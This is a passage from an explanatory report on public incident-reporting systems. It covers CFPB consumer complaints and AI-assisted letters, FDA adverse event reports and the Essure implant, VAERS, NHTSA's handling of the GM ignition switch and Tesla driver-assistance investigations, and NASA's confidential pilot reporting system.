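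Influencers can produce a wave of complaints very quickly. According to McKenna, one template letter misquotes a 1926 Missouri court case to argue that a debt doesn't exist. It had circulated for about twenty years before a TikTok video in November 2024 and a post in a paid online community in January 2025 revived it. Consumers filed it more than 28,000 times in 2025. Another template appeared on January 16, 2025, the day the CFPB announced a case against Block, the company behind the payment service Cash App, and nearly 10,000 copies arrived the next day. The CFPB's own figures also show a spike in complaints about bank accounts after it announced several cases in early 2025. These are clear examples of stimulated reporting, and the CFPB's announcement helped to set off the complaints in the Block case.

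AI tools plausibly caused some of the recent growth, but nobody has shown how much. Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) estimated that about 18 percent of the text in complaints was AI-assisted by August 2024, though a person who uses ChatGPT to improve a letter might well have complained anyway. The CFPB blames AI agents that can file complaints by themselves, but its annual report doesn't include a count of such filings. Complaints had already nearly tripled between 2019 and 2021, before ChatGPT existed.

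Weaker enforcement might add to the volume of complaints, because people whose errors go unresolved may complain again. In March 2026 ProPublica's *Credit Bureaus Are Leaving More Mistakes on Frustrated Consumers' Reports* found that TransUnion and Experian had sharply reduced the share of complaints they resolved in the consumer's favour after the Trump administration weakened the CFPB. TransUnion's rate began to fall in the summer of 2025 and had roughly halved by October. The credit bureaus replied that many complaints are illegitimate. If that fully explained the fall, Equifax's rate would probably have fallen similarly, because people often send the same letter to all three bureaus. The volume of complaints had already doubled in 2024, so weaker enforcement can have contributed only to the later part of the rise.

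For the growth since 2023, mass-produced letters have the strongest evidence. Influencers and paid services spread them, and software makes them cheaper to send.

### Whether AI-assisted complaints do better

Shin, Kim and Shin (2026), in *The adoption and efficacy of large language models in US consumer financial complaints*, ran 1.1 million complaint narratives from March 2015 to March 2024 through an AI-text detector. They counted a complaint as AI-written only if it scored at least 99 percent. By that strict measure, the AI-written share rose from almost nothing before ChatGPT to 9.8 percent in March 2024.

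After ChatGPT's release, 49.3 percent of complaints probably written by AI won some relief, compared with 39.9 percent of those probably written by people. But the two groups may have differed in other ways, so the researchers looked at how many households in the consumer's zip code had internet access and how many residents spoke a language other than English at home. They chose these factors because they expected them to affect whether people used AI, but not to affect the company's decision in any other way. Neither factor predicted who won relief before ChatGPT, which gives the method some support. Using this method, they estimated that AI use raised the chance of relief by 6.9 percentage points. People who would otherwise have been less likely to win relief were also more likely to use AI.

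They also ran three experiments in which 1,010 people acted as complaint handlers and rated, from 1 to 7, how likely they would be to offer compensation. ChatGPT had edited some of the complaints to make them read better without changing the facts. The edited versions scored about 0.3 points higher in two experiments and 0.17 points higher in the third, where edited and unedited complaints were equally long. Participants in two of the experiments had worked in finance.

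The effects are modest, but they suggest that better writing helps win relief even when the facts are the same. That helps both people with real grievances and poor English and firms that sell bogus disputes, and a text detector can't tell them apart. The field data end in early 2024, and companies may since have learned to discount polished letters. Shin and colleagues suggest that the CFPB build AI writing help into its form and audit whether companies treat complaints with similar facts alike.

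### What the CFPB changed in 2026

The CFPB added warning notices to its complaint form on February 4. They tell consumers not to complain about a credit report until they have disputed the error with the credit bureau and waited 45 days. The notices appear even to someone complaining about a mortgage, and consumers must agree to statements about their eligibility before continuing, according to the National Consumer Law Center's *Despite new hurdles, consumers should continue to submit complaints* (2026). The credit bureaus' trade group had written to the agency about the form on January 27, and consumer groups believe the agency gave the industry what it wanted.

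The Fair Credit Reporting Act sets out how people dispute errors with a credit bureau, and the CFPB says some credit repair firms use its complaint form to get around that process. Chi Chi Wu of the National Consumer Law Center replies that disputing an error with the bureau first gives people certain rights, but that the law that created the CFPB doesn't require it.

On June 24 the agency announced a larger set of changes, among the most significant since it began taking complaints in 2011, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB Announces Major Overhaul of Consumer Complaint System* (2026). People who open an online account must now verify both an e-mail address and a mobile phone number, and third parties must disclose their involvement. A new manual explains when companies should use each closure category, and consistent categories should make the relief figures more useful. The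 agency is also considering another category for users who seem to be abusing the process.

The CFPB also redefined its backlog to include only complaints that have waited more than 30 days, so the reported backlog could shrink even if staff handle no more complaints than before. A staffing plan would cut the complaint-handling team by 40 percent from its size at the start of 2025, according to WTOP.

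None of this had stopped the growth by autumn. According to the GAO, the CFPB sent companies almost as many complaints in the first nine months of 2026 as in all of 2025.

### The dispute over publishing unverified complaints

On August 14 the CFPB stopped publishing narratives and the accompanying charts. It argued that narratives are one-sided and unverified and don't always describe a breach of the law, so publishing them could mislead shoppers and damage companies' reputations for no good reason. The agency still collects complaints and maintains the database, and it moved the old narratives to an online reading room for freedom of information releases.

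Lenders had wanted this for years. The American Financial Services Association, a lenders' trade group, objected that the system had little quality control and that the group's members spent money answering complaints with no factual basis, according to JD Supra's *Consumer Financial Services Bites of the Month* (2026). National Law Review's *CFPB Ends Publication of Consumer Complaint Narratives and Data Visualizations* (2026) adds that some consumers assumed any complaint on a government website must be valid, and that complaints against the wrong company were not isolated cases.

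Consumer groups accuse the agency of hiding corporate wrongdoing. Protect Borrowers' *Bureau Announces Plans to Suppress Consumer Complaint Information* (2026) points out that families lose information they could use when shopping for a mortgage or credit card.

The CFPB is right that an unverified story proves little about one company, but outsiders can search large numbers of stories for patterns, which is a stronger reason to publish them. The studies of AI-assisted writing and McKenna's count of copied letters both relied on published narratives. Much of the public evidence that people are misusing the system therefore came from material the CFPB no longer releases. Outsiders can still study the old narratives, but they have no new ones to check whether the 2026 changes reduced the copying.

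The publication Money found that the CFPB had stopped sending credit reporting complaints to the Federal Trade Commission. The commission confirmed this but said it still receives other data. According to Money, the Dodd-Frank Act requires the CFPB to share the complaints.

### What the GAO could not verify

According to FedScoop, the CFPB declined to answer the GAO's routine questions about how it maintains and analyses complaint data and how reliable the data are, and referred the auditors to published information. The GAO therefore could not independently verify the CFPB's concerns, including those about duplicate and fraudulent complaints. It did check the data for gaps, obvious errors and consistency with published figures, and judged them reliable enough to describe trends since 2018 in the number and type of complaints sent to companies. This supports the growth figures but does not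 show how many complaints are true. The CFPB's general counsel called the auditors' comments misleading and said the complaint system was working well.

The audit's findings on enforcement are firmer. The GAO found that the CFPB had closed 83 percent of its ongoing examinations and dropped 57 percent of its enforcement cases, saying they did not fit its new priorities. Almost 40 percent of the CFPB's staff left between January 2025 and July 2026. It has opened one enforcement case since adopting the new priorities, compared with between 8 and 56 a year in the past.

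## Reports of harm from medicines and devices: the Essure implant

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medicines and medical devices, receives roughly 6 million reports a year according to Practical Neurology, about as many as the CFPB. People who file these adverse event reports don't have to know whether the product caused the harm. As with complaints about banks, the FDA publishes many unverified reports. It uses the reports mainly to decide what to examine more closely. Thousands of women used this channel to get a safety review of the contraceptive implant Essure, which the FDA had not thought necessary.

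### Who reports, and where the reports go

A device manufacturer that learns its product may have contributed to a death or serious injury must generally tell the FDA within 30 days. It must also report malfunctions that could do such harm if they happened again. Drug companies have 15 days to report a serious reaction that the drug's label doesn't mention. Patients and doctors can report voluntarily through the FDA's MedWatch programme, so a woman with an implant can report her symptoms herself, even if her doctor thinks they are unrelated to it.

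The FDA sends copies of voluntary device reports to the manufacturer, which files its own report if it thinks the event meets the criteria for mandatory reporting. One injury can then appear in the database twice. According to the FDA's *Review of the Essure System for Hysteroscopic Sterilization* (2015), staff usually can't match the two reports accurately.

Until 2026 the FDA kept separate public databases for drugs, vaccines, devices and other products. On March 11 it launched a single replacement, the Adverse Event Monitoring System (CIDRAP, *FDA announces AEMS, new adverse-event database to replace VAERS*). Device reports were due to join it in May. The new system publishes reports in real time instead of every quarter, according to Pharmaceutical Commerce's *FDA Vowes Improved Adverse Event Reporting With AEMS*. The launch did not change what companies must report, as Morgan Lewis'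 *Adverse Events Centralized* (2026) points out. Patients and doctors will see new reports sooner, but people will also be able to quote reports that staff have not had time to look into. Reed Smith, a law firm, notes that expert witnesses for people suing manufacturers will also find the new dashboard useful.

### Why reports show neither causes nor rates

Suppose a woman receives an implant in March and begins to have severe headaches in May. The implant may have caused them, or she may be one of the many people who would have started having headaches that spring anyway. Her report is truthful either way. She can describe what happened and when, but she can't observe what would have happened without the implant.

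Reports can't establish how often a product causes harm, because they give a poor estimate of how many people were harmed and no information about how many used it. Doctors had carried out more than 750,000 Essure procedures worldwide by early 2013, and the FDA had received 943 reports by October of that year, or about one for every 800 procedures. But in the two trials that supported the device's approval, between 4 and 6 percent of women had it removed within five years. Not every removal means the device did harm, but one in 800 would have been far too low an estimate of the rate of problems.

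Most harm is never reported. *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries that had compared reports with the number of reactions found by other means. In the median study, 94 percent of reactions had gone unreported. The studies varied too much to estimate the true number of reactions by multiplying reports by a fixed factor. In the middle half of them, the unreported share ran from 82 to 98 percent, so 20 reports could represent about 110 reactions or 1,000.

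The share of harm that goes unreported also changes over time. Stimulated reporting can multiply the count for one product within months, even if no more people are being harmed. The additional reports may well be true, and often describe old injuries that nobody had thought to report, but they mean that a rising count can't be taken as evidence of growing danger.

### A screening statistic

Staff can't read millions of reports with equal care, so they use statistics to look for unusual patterns. One of the simplest is the proportional reporting ratio. It takes the share of a product's reports that mention a particular effect and divides it by the same share for all other products. Suppose the FDA has 1,000 reports about a drug, of which 20 mention liver failure, and 100,000 reports about everything else, of which 200 do:

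(20 ÷ 1,000) ÷ (200 ÷ 100,000) = 0.02 ÷ 0.002 = 10

If the drug were like the others, about 2 of its reports would mention liver failure instead of 20. A common rule of thumb is to look further when the ratio is at least 2, there are at least three reports and chance is an unlikely explanation.

The calculation includes only people who reported something, so a ratio of 10 doesn't mean that the drug makes liver failure ten times as likely. Suppose lawyers advertise for clients with liver failure, and 200 more users of the drug report it. Then 220 of 1,200 reports mention it and the ratio jumps to about 92, though nobody else has fallen ill. If a social media campaign instead persuades 9,000 users to report that the drug tastes bad, only 20 of 10,000 reports mention liver failure, so the ratio falls to 1 and the warning disappears.

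A high ratio is therefore a reason to read the 20 reports. The reviewer removes duplicates and checks whether the liver failure began after the patient took the drug, whether it improved when the patient stopped, and whether another medicine or illness explains it better. If the drug still looks like a possible cause, researchers can compare users with similar non-users in insurance or hospital records, or the FDA can order the company to run a study. By law the FDA must regularly screen its reports on drugs and post the potential risks it finds, but a posting does not mean the agency has concluded the drug caused the harm.

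### Essure from approval to withdrawal

Essure consisted of two small metal coils, which a doctor inserted through the cervix into the fallopian tubes. Over about three months, scar tissue grew around the coils and blocked the tubes. The procedure needed no incision or general anaesthetic, which made it an attractive alternative to surgical sterilisation.

The FDA approved Essure on November 4, 2002, based on two trials in which 745 women had the procedure. Neither trial had a comparison group, according to FDA's *Essure Summary of Study Results extracted from PAS Study Status web page*. The trials could show that the coils prevented pregnancy, since no woman who relied on them became pregnant, but they could not show whether women had more pain with the coils than they would have had after ordinary sterilisation.

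For a decade the FDA received few reports about Essure. It had received 943 by October 25, 2013, including 606 of pain and 116 of a coil that had moved, according to NBC Washington's *FDA Response to Essure Complaints*. MD+DI's *Are These Medical Devices Safe?* reports that the FDA reviewed them and found no new safety problems.

Patients had meanwhile begun to find each other through Essure Problems, a Facebook group that Angie Firmalino founded in 2011. She told Reuters Events' *Essure* that nobody had properly informed her of the device's risks before her procedure. KQED described a member who had put most of her symptoms down to ageing until she missed a period in July 2012 and found the group, which had more than 18,000 members. The group let these women compare symptoms with people who had the same implant, which neither the FDA nor individual doctors had done for them. News coverage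 and a campaign by the consumer advocate Erin Brockovich followed in 2013.

The number of reports then rose steeply, to 5,093 by the end of May 2015. By the end of that year it was about 9,900, according to RAPS, a professional society for people who work in medical regulation. Patients sent most of the new reports. The FDA noticed that many described events from earlier years, as one would expect from stimulated reporting. When the FDA asked several large foreign regulators about their experience, they reported the same types of problem but received, on average, fewer than 20 to 30 reports a year. The United States brought in about 80 percent of the device's sales revenue, which explains some of that difference, but probably not most of it.

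In February 2015 lawyers for a group of women filed a citizen petition, which anyone may send to the FDA, asking the agency to withdraw Essure's approval. They alleged that the company behind the trials had altered patients' records. This allegation was specific enough to check, and the FDA said its staff went back to the original forms of all 745 women and counted 268 modifications, but the approval stood. Bayer, the German company that had bought the device's maker in 2013, defended Essure with five-year trial data in which no more than 7 percent of women reported pelvic pain at any visit. However, Fierce Biotech's *Under FDA investigation, Bayer releases new data on Essure contraceptive* notes that the trial had excluded women who already had chronic pain. The trial also had no comparison group.

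An expert panel met in public on September 24, 2015 to discuss the device's benefits and risks. The FDA gives this order for what followed:

- In February 2016 it ordered Bayer to compare Essure with surgical sterilisation in a new study. The FDA also decided to require a boxed warning, its most prominent kind, and a checklist for patients to go through with their doctors. Both became part of the approved labelling that year.
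- In April 2018 it restricted sales to health care providers who agreed to review the checklist with each patient and give her the opportunity to sign it.
- In July 2018 Bayer told the FDA that it would stop selling Essure in the United States at the end of the year. The company gave business reasons, and the FDA never withdrew its approval.

### Most reports came after the decisions

The FDA had received 73,678 reports about Essure by the end of 2024, according to its *Problems Reported with Essure*. About four-fifths arrived in 2017 or later, after the FDA had ordered the study and the boxed warning, and more than half arrived after sales had ended.

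| Year | Reports received | Share citing litigation |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 11,854 | 73% |
| 2018 | 6,000 | 73% |
| 2019 | 15,083 | 95% |
| 2020 | 16,086 | 91% |
| 2021 | 3,701 | 63% |
| 2022 | 1,606 | 44% |
| 2023 | 3,626 | 76% |
| 2024 | 803 | 27% |

From 2016 Bayer sent most of the reports, often because women suing the company had described their injuries in court documents. Bayer also extracted 57,802 reportable events, including 115 reports of deaths, from the many social media posts it received in the litigation, and sent them to the FDA in ten spreadsheets. The events came from comment threads, often without dates or medical details, and the FDA could not tell how many it already knew about. The annual total of reports was highest in 2020, when doctors in the United States could no longer implant Essure, so the totals alone could mislead readers about when the device was most dangerous.

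The few thousand reports the FDA received between 2013 and 2015 influenced it far more than the tens of thousands that came later. The early reports raised a question the FDA had considered settled, and the later ones mostly repeated it.

The FDA also missed reports of fetal deaths because it relied on how staff had classified them. In 2016 Madris Tomes, who runs a firm that analyses device reports, searched more than 10,000 Essure reports and found 303 that described a fetal death. The FDA had previously given the number as five. According to RAPS, the FDA counted reports marked as deaths, while Tomes also looked at the text of those marked as injuries or malfunctions. This doesn't show that Essure caused the losses, since miscarriage is common. But the FDA already had the information, and an outsider could find it only because the reports were public.

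### What the reports established and what needed a study

The reports were good evidence of mechanical failures, because a surgeon who finds a coil in a woman's abdomen doesn't need a comparison group to work out where it came from. The FDA received 9,838 reports of perforation and 6,033 reports that the device or part of it had moved. Doctors already knew that both could happen, since 7 of the 227 women in one of the original trials had a perforation, but the reports gave many examples of the consequences.

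The reports also showed that women could become pregnant with Essure in place, although none had in the trials. They weren't enough to tell whether this happened more often than with other methods. Allen, a physician, summarised a study in which the five-year pregnancy rate was about a quarter lower after Essure-type sterilisation than after surgical sterilisation, after researchers adjusted for differences between the women.

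Pain and heavy bleeding are much harder to attribute to the implant, because both are common in women without one. Recovery after the coils were removed is only limited evidence that they were the cause. In the removal reports from 2017 and 2018 that gave an outcome, 43 percent of women had recovered fully and another 45 percent partly. But two-thirds of the removal reports gave no outcome, and surgeons often removed the device by hysterectomy, which stops menstrual bleeding whatever caused it. Tiredness, hair loss and similar complaints are harder still. Many reports listed more than ten symptoms, so a single report could add to the counts for ten different effects.

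The study that the FDA had ordered compared women who chose Essure with women who chose laparoscopic sterilisation, keyhole surgery to close the tubes. Its interim results from 2023, which MedTech Dive reported, were as follows:

| Outcome | Essure | Laparoscopic sterilisation |
|---|---|---|
| Further gynaecological surgery | 23.9% | 7.6% |
| Chronic pelvic or lower abdominal pain | 14.4% | 10.2% |
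| Abnormal bleeding | 21.6% | 20.8% |

The difference in surgery is the largest, partly because a woman without an implant has nothing to remove. Some women may also have asked for removal because of what they had read about Essure. The modest difference in pain supports the patients' reports, but the results for bleeding give them little support. In the first interim results in 2020, the Essure group had clearly more bleeding (16.3 against 10.2 percent), according to MDedge's *FDA updates info on postmarketing surveillance study of Essure*, but by 2023 the gap had almost disappeared.

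The study was weaker than the FDA had intended. Bayer had planned to recruit 1,400 women for each group, but only 307 had received Essure by April 2019 (Mezher, 2019, *FDA Updates on Essure Postmarketing Study*). By 2023 half of the participants had dropped out. The women also chose their own method, after years of bad publicity, so the two groups may have differed from the start. According to the registry entry, *Study to Assess Outcomes in Women Undergoing Either Hysteroscopic Sterilization*, follow-up ended in December 2024. The FDA planned a final analysis after that.

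The courts did not settle the question either. Bayer agreed to pay about $1.6 billion to resolve around 90 percent of the US claims without admitting liability, according to The Pharma Letter's *$1.6 billion settlement for US Essure claims*. In December 2024 an Australian judge rejected a class action on behalf of more than 1,400 women. He found that the evidence did not show an increased risk of chronic pelvic pain or painful periods, according to Mondaq's *Contraceptive class action against Bayer fails*.

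The patients were right that the FDA knew too little about Essure, and probably right that the implant caused some women lasting pain, but their reports couldn't establish how many. A study with a comparison group, started when the device was approved, would have answered that question much better than one that started 14 years later, when few women still wanted it.

### When people treat open reports as proof

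The Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS), which the FDA runs jointly with the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), also accepts reports from anyone. About twenty years ago, a doctor named James Laidler reported that a flu vaccine had turned him into the Incredible Hulk. The system accepted his report. A staff member then phoned him to ask for permission to delete it, and he agreed.

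Accurate reports can mislead many more people than joke reports. In May 2021 the television presenter Tucker Carlson cited VAERS when he told viewers that 3,362 people had apparently died after COVID-19 vaccination. More than 100 million Americans had received at least one dose by then. Slightly under 1 percent of Americans die in an ordinary year, so more than 16,000 people would die every week in any group of 100 million with average health. The government had also required vaccine providers to report deaths after COVID-19 vaccination, whatever they thought the cause was. VAERS would therefore have received thousands of death reports even if the vaccines had killed nobody, so the total could not show whether they had killed anyone.

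The agencies try to prevent this kind of mistake. They display warnings about what the data can't show, and staff seek medical records for serious reports. They then test suspicions in the Vaccine Safety Datalink, which uses the records of several large health care organisations to compare how often an illness occurs in people who have and haven't just had a vaccine. Following up reports worked well in 1999, when VAERS had received 15 reports of a bowel blockage in babies given RotaShield, a new rotavirus vaccine. The CDC recommended suspending its use in July, further studies quickly compared vaccinated babies with others and found a real risk, and the manufacturer withdrew the vaccine in October.

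Critics think the safeguards are too weak. Some researchers and doctors object that the warnings get lost when somebody copies a number into a post or a speech. People who believe that a vaccine injured them complain that nobody follows up their reports. Block's (2023) BMJ investigation, *Is the US's Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System Broken?*, found patients and doctors who had heard little or nothing after reporting serious harm. It also found that the public database contained only initial reports, while the agencies kept corrections and updates in a private one. Criticism of the private database seems especially fair, because outsiders can't see whether staff confirmed a report or ruled it out.

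Officials can also claim more than reports support. In November 2025 Vinay Prasad, then head of the FDA's vaccine division, told staff in a memo that at least 10 children had died because of COVID-19 vaccination. He based this on a review of 96 reported deaths but did not include details of the cases. Twelve former FDA commissioners objected in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. A careful review of individual deaths can sometimes identify a cause, for example through an autopsy, but other doctors can't judge whether this review did without seeing the evidence.

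## Car owners' complaints and pilots' confidential reports

Even a rough answer on whether Essure caused women's pain required a comparison study. The cause of a car's failure is often easier to find, because an engineer can take the car apart and read the data it recorded. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety in the United States, takes complaints from owners and can order a manufacturer to recall a dangerous model. American pilots, by contrast, report their own mistakes to the space agency NASA, which has no power over pilots or airlines.

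### From an owner's complaint to a recall

Suppose a car stalls on a highway and the dealer can't find the fault. The owner's complaint to NHTSA may then go through these steps:

1. The owner fills in an online form, identifies the car and the parts that seem to have failed, and describes what happened.
2. Screeners in NHTSA's Office of Defects Investigation look for similar complaints, earlier recalls and repair bulletins. They also have "early warning" data, which manufacturers must file every quarter and which include all claims of death or injury. No fixed number of complaints triggers an investigation, according to *NHTSA's Process for Issuing a Recall*. Staff consider how often a problem occurs and how severe it could be, as NHTSA's *Resources Related to Investigations and Recalls* explains.
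3. If the problem looks serious, the office opens a preliminary evaluation and sends the manufacturer a letter demanding information. It then closes the case, obtains a recall or moves to the next step.
4. In an engineering analysis, staff test vehicles and demand more detailed data.
5. The manufacturer recalls the model and repairs it free of charge, either voluntarily or because NHTSA orders it to. NHTSA can later open a recall query to check whether the repair worked.

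An NHTSA presentation gives targets of four months for a preliminary evaluation and twelve for an engineering analysis, but the agency often takes longer. The Department of Transportation's internal watchdog, the DOT Office of Inspector General (2023), found that the agency had not met its timeliness goals.

### The ignition switch

In February 2014 General Motors (GM) began recalling cars, eventually 8.7 million, because the ignition switch could slip out of the "run" position while the car was moving. When it slipped, the engine cut out and the power steering, power brakes and air bags were disabled. GM's compensation fund had approved 114 death claims by June 2015.

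NHTSA had received its first complaints about the problem in 2003, according to *Inadequate Data and Analysis Undermine NHTSA's Efforts* (2015), an audit by the DOT Office of Inspector General. The audit counted 9,266 complaints about the recalled models before the recall. Many of these concerned other faults or lacked detail, but some described the defect exactly. In September 2003 the driver of a Saturn Ion reported that the engine had shut off three times, twice at 65 miles per hour, when the driver's knee hit the keys. NHTSA's contractors filed this complaint under headlight switches. In June 2005 the owner of a Chevrolet Cobalt sent NHTSA a copy of her letter to GM, which called the problem "a safety/recall issue if there ever was one" and explained that a service manager had turned the switch by hitting her keychain with his knee.

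In 2007, a Wisconsin state trooper investigating a fatal Cobalt crash found that the ignition switch had apparently slipped before the impact, which would explain why the air bags didn't deploy. He also found five complaints on NHTSA's website about Cobalt ignitions turning off. GM gave the trooper's report to NHTSA, but neither of the two employees who reviewed it recorded the link between the switch and the air bags.

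That September a screener proposed investigating air bags that had failed to deploy in Cobalts and Ions, citing 29 crashes and four deaths. A panel rejected the proposal in November without recording why. Staff later told the auditors that the panel had blamed unbelted drivers and cars leaving the road, which reflected a misunderstanding of how air bags work. An investigator had also found that the two models had a similar rate of air bag complaints to comparable cars. That comparison was a poor test because it left out complaints from people whose engines had stalled without a crash, and those complaints contained the explanation for the air bag failures.

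The panel wanted somebody to keep watching the problem, but the screener assigned to do so left in 2008 and nobody took over. In 2011 the office compared 22 vehicles with possible air bag problems. The Cobalt ranked only 15th in consumer complaints but second in reported injuries and fourth in deaths, and the office still didn't investigate.

The audit blamed several weaknesses in how the office worked:

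- One employee screened all incoming complaints, about 330 a day in 2014, and spent half the day on other duties. That left less than a minute for each complaint. He set about 90 percent aside.
- By his estimate, half to three-quarters of complaints named the wrong part, and a quarter lacked the detail needed to tell whether there was a safety problem. The form didn't define its categories or accept photographs.
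- Three screeners responsible for air bags had no training in them.
- Managers disagreed about how much evidence an investigation required, and preferred cases likely to end in a recall. In 2013 they declined 32 of 56 proposals concerning cars and other light vehicles, 18 of them without documented reasons.
- The office relied on an "honor system" for manufacturers' data. GM had filed similar ignition reports under different codes. When it began sending documents in a newer Word format, NHTSA's software couldn't read them, and staff noticed only after the recall.

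The audit did not examine whether GM had told NHTSA everything it knew, so it can't show how much of the delay was GM's fault. NHTSA also had only eight advanced screeners for nearly 78,000 complaints in 2014. The agency pointed out that its investigations over the previous decade had led to 1,889 recalls. But the owners and the trooper had supplied enough information to justify an investigation in 2007. The office was already setting most complaints aside, so more of them would probably not have helped.

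NHTSA accepted all 17 recommendations. The defects office had about 40 people at the time of the audit and later grew to more than 90, according to NHTSA. The 2023 audit found that the office had improved its data systems and the way it chose cases, despite the delays.

### Investigations of Tesla's software

Tesla sells two driver-assistance systems that use cameras and software to steer, accelerate and brake. Autopilot mainly keeps a car in its lane at a suitable distance from the car ahead. Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, also handles turns and traffic lights. Drivers using either system must pay attention and remain responsible.

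NHTSA's 2021 Standing General Order requires manufacturers to report certain crashes involving driver-assistance or automated driving systems. NHTSA had no such source of information for the ignition switch. The table shows what information NHTSA had when it opened five investigations.

| Subject | Opened | Vehicles | Owner complaints | Other reports | Latest stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autopilot crashes at emergency scenes | August 2021 | 765,000 | 0 | 11 crashes | Closed after a recall of 2.03 million vehicles |
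| Sudden "phantom" braking | February 2022 | 416,000 | 354 | – | Closed with no action by Tesla |
| FSD in poor visibility | October 2024 | 2.41 million | 0 | 4 crash reports under the order | Engineering analysis since March 2026 |
| Crashes while a car drives itself to its owner (Actually Smart Summon) | January 2025 | 2.59 million | 1 | 3 media reports | Closed after software updates |
| FSD breaking traffic laws | October 2025 | 2.88 million | 44 | 11 crash reports under the order, 3 media reports | Preliminary evaluation |

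Owners complained most about things that startled them. A car that brakes hard on an empty highway frightens its driver, who can usually still file a complaint afterward. Publicity also increased the number of complaints. Owners sent hundreds after a Washington Post report in February 2022, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2022), but The Brake Report dates the start of the rise to November 2021, so the Post report can't have caused all of it.

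The deadliest problem, with Tesla's Autopilot, produced hardly any complaints. By the end of its investigation, NHTSA had identified 467 relevant crashes, at least 13 of them fatal. Only 12 of the 467 appeared in owners' complaints, according to NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024). NHTSA learned of most of the crashes from Tesla, reports under the order or the media. The low number of complaints is understandable, because the main finding was that Autopilot did too little to keep drivers attentive. Drivers who weren't watching the road have little reason to tell the government, and may not think of their inattention as a defect in the car.

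A single complaint can still be valuable if the regulator can ask for more information. According to Fortune (2025), Tesla had reported no Smart Summon crashes under the order, and NHTSA opened its case with one owner's complaint and three media reports. By the time it closed the case, NHTSA had counted 97 crashes, none with injuries, and Tesla had supplied the reports of 82 of them.

In the traffic-law case, owners' complaints, crash reports and media reports supported each other. Owners described cars driving through red lights or turning into oncoming traffic, and the crash reports showed that some of these errors had injured people. NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) explains that several incidents happened at the same junction in Joppa, Maryland, which suggested a repeatable fault. NHTSA understood that Tesla had since fixed the problem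 there. In a later letter, NHTSA put the totals at 62 complaints, 14 crash reports and four media reports.

Owners can also describe an incident correctly but be wrong about its cause. On December 4, 2026, NHTSA rejected a petition to recall about 2.2 million Teslas for sudden acceleration, as Teslarati's *Tesla gets a big win regarding 2.2 million vehicle sudden acceleration recall* reported. The agency reviewed complaints and information from Tesla and concluded that drivers had probably pressed the wrong pedal. It had denied a similar petition in 2021 after finding pedal errors in every case where the car's recorded data were available.

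### Whether the Autopilot recall worked

The December 2023 recall was a software update intended to improve warnings and keep drivers attentive. By January 2026 nearly 99 percent of the affected vehicles had received it (NHTSA, *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838*, 2026), a rate that few recalls requiring a visit to a garage could match.

Installing an update doesn't prove that it solves the problem. On the day NHTSA closed the investigation, it opened a recall query because it had identified 20 crashes after the update and was concerned about the results of its own tests (NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024)). One part of the remedy was off by default, and NHTSA found that drivers could change the setting even while driving. In October 2026, a Tesla drove into a closed section of a California freeway and seriously injured two officers in a parked patrol car. The driver reportedly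 said he had been asleep with FSD on, but investigators have not confirmed that it was active (Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026)).

### What made these reviews possible

Every car has an identification number, so NHTSA can match an owner's complaint to a model, a software version and often a crash record. A failure such as running a red light is also easy for any driver to recognise, and it breaks the law. A chatbot user, by contrast, may not know which version of a model gave a harmful answer, or whether the answer broke any rule.

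NHTSA can also demand evidence that no owner has. In July 2026, as part of its investigation of FSD in poor visibility, it asked Tesla for crash logs, video, test results and internal messages about a document called "Radar Saves Us". Tesla had stopped using radar and relied on cameras alone. NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) also demands the miles driven each month in each driving mode. With those figures and a reliable count of crashes, NHTSA could calculate crash rates.

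By March 2026 NHTSA knew of nine crashes in poor visibility, but it thought limits in Tesla's internal data could have led to under-reporting (NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026)). That preliminary evaluation took 17 months, more than four times the target in NHTSA's presentation.

Finally, NHTSA can order a recall, which gives a manufacturer a strong reason to offer one first, as Tesla did with Autopilot. Outsiders cannot easily judge whether the agency uses its powers well. Land Line's *Tesla ‘self-driving’ feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation* reports that nearly all of the 55 documents on the visibility investigation's public page were redacted or were Tesla's requests for redaction. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) describes the same difficulty with the federal crash records.

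### Why pilots report to NASA

On December 1, 1974, a TWA airliner on its way to Dulles airport, near Washington, hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood an instruction and descended too early. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same kind of instruction and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached TWA's pilots.

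The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates flying, set up a reporting programme in 1975. It soon realised that pilots would hesitate to admit mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so it asked NASA to receive the reports instead. NASA has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System since 1976. Pilots, air traffic controllers, cabin crew and mechanics now send it around 100,000 reports a year.

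A pilot who misreads an instruction and climbs to the wrong altitude can report it to NASA on a form with a separate strip for name and contact details. Analysts with aviation experience read the report and may phone the pilot with questions. NASA then date-stamps the strip and returns it to the pilot without keeping a copy. Before adding the report to a public database, staff remove the names of people and companies and replace the exact date and time with a month and a block of several hours. NASA says it has never exposed the identity of anyone who filed a report.

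FAA rules forbid the agency to use these reports in enforcement, except for information about accidents and crimes, which NASA passes on with the names included. The FAA may still learn about the altitude error from a controller or from radar, and can put a violation on the pilot's record. But it will not impose a fine or suspension if the pilot sent NASA a report within ten days, the mistake was unintentional, and the FAA has not found the pilot in violation in the previous five years. The waiver does not cover crimes, accidents or cases that show the pilot is unqualified or incompetent. The returned strip proves that the pilot reported in time.

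This protection is narrower than the "immunity" pilots often call it, but it gives them a good reason to report errors that nobody else may have noticed. Car owners who complain to NHTSA take no comparable risk. AI workers may need to include their own mistakes in their reports, so a body that receives reports but has no enforcement power could be useful alongside a regulator.

When a report points to a continuing hazard, such as a confusing chart or runway sign, NASA sends an alert to whoever can correct it, usually the FAA, an airport or a manufacturer. It also publishes lessons from reports in a monthly newsletter, *Callback*. NASA doesn't investigate whether a report is true, and it can't make anyone act on an alert.

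### Whether the reports made flying safer

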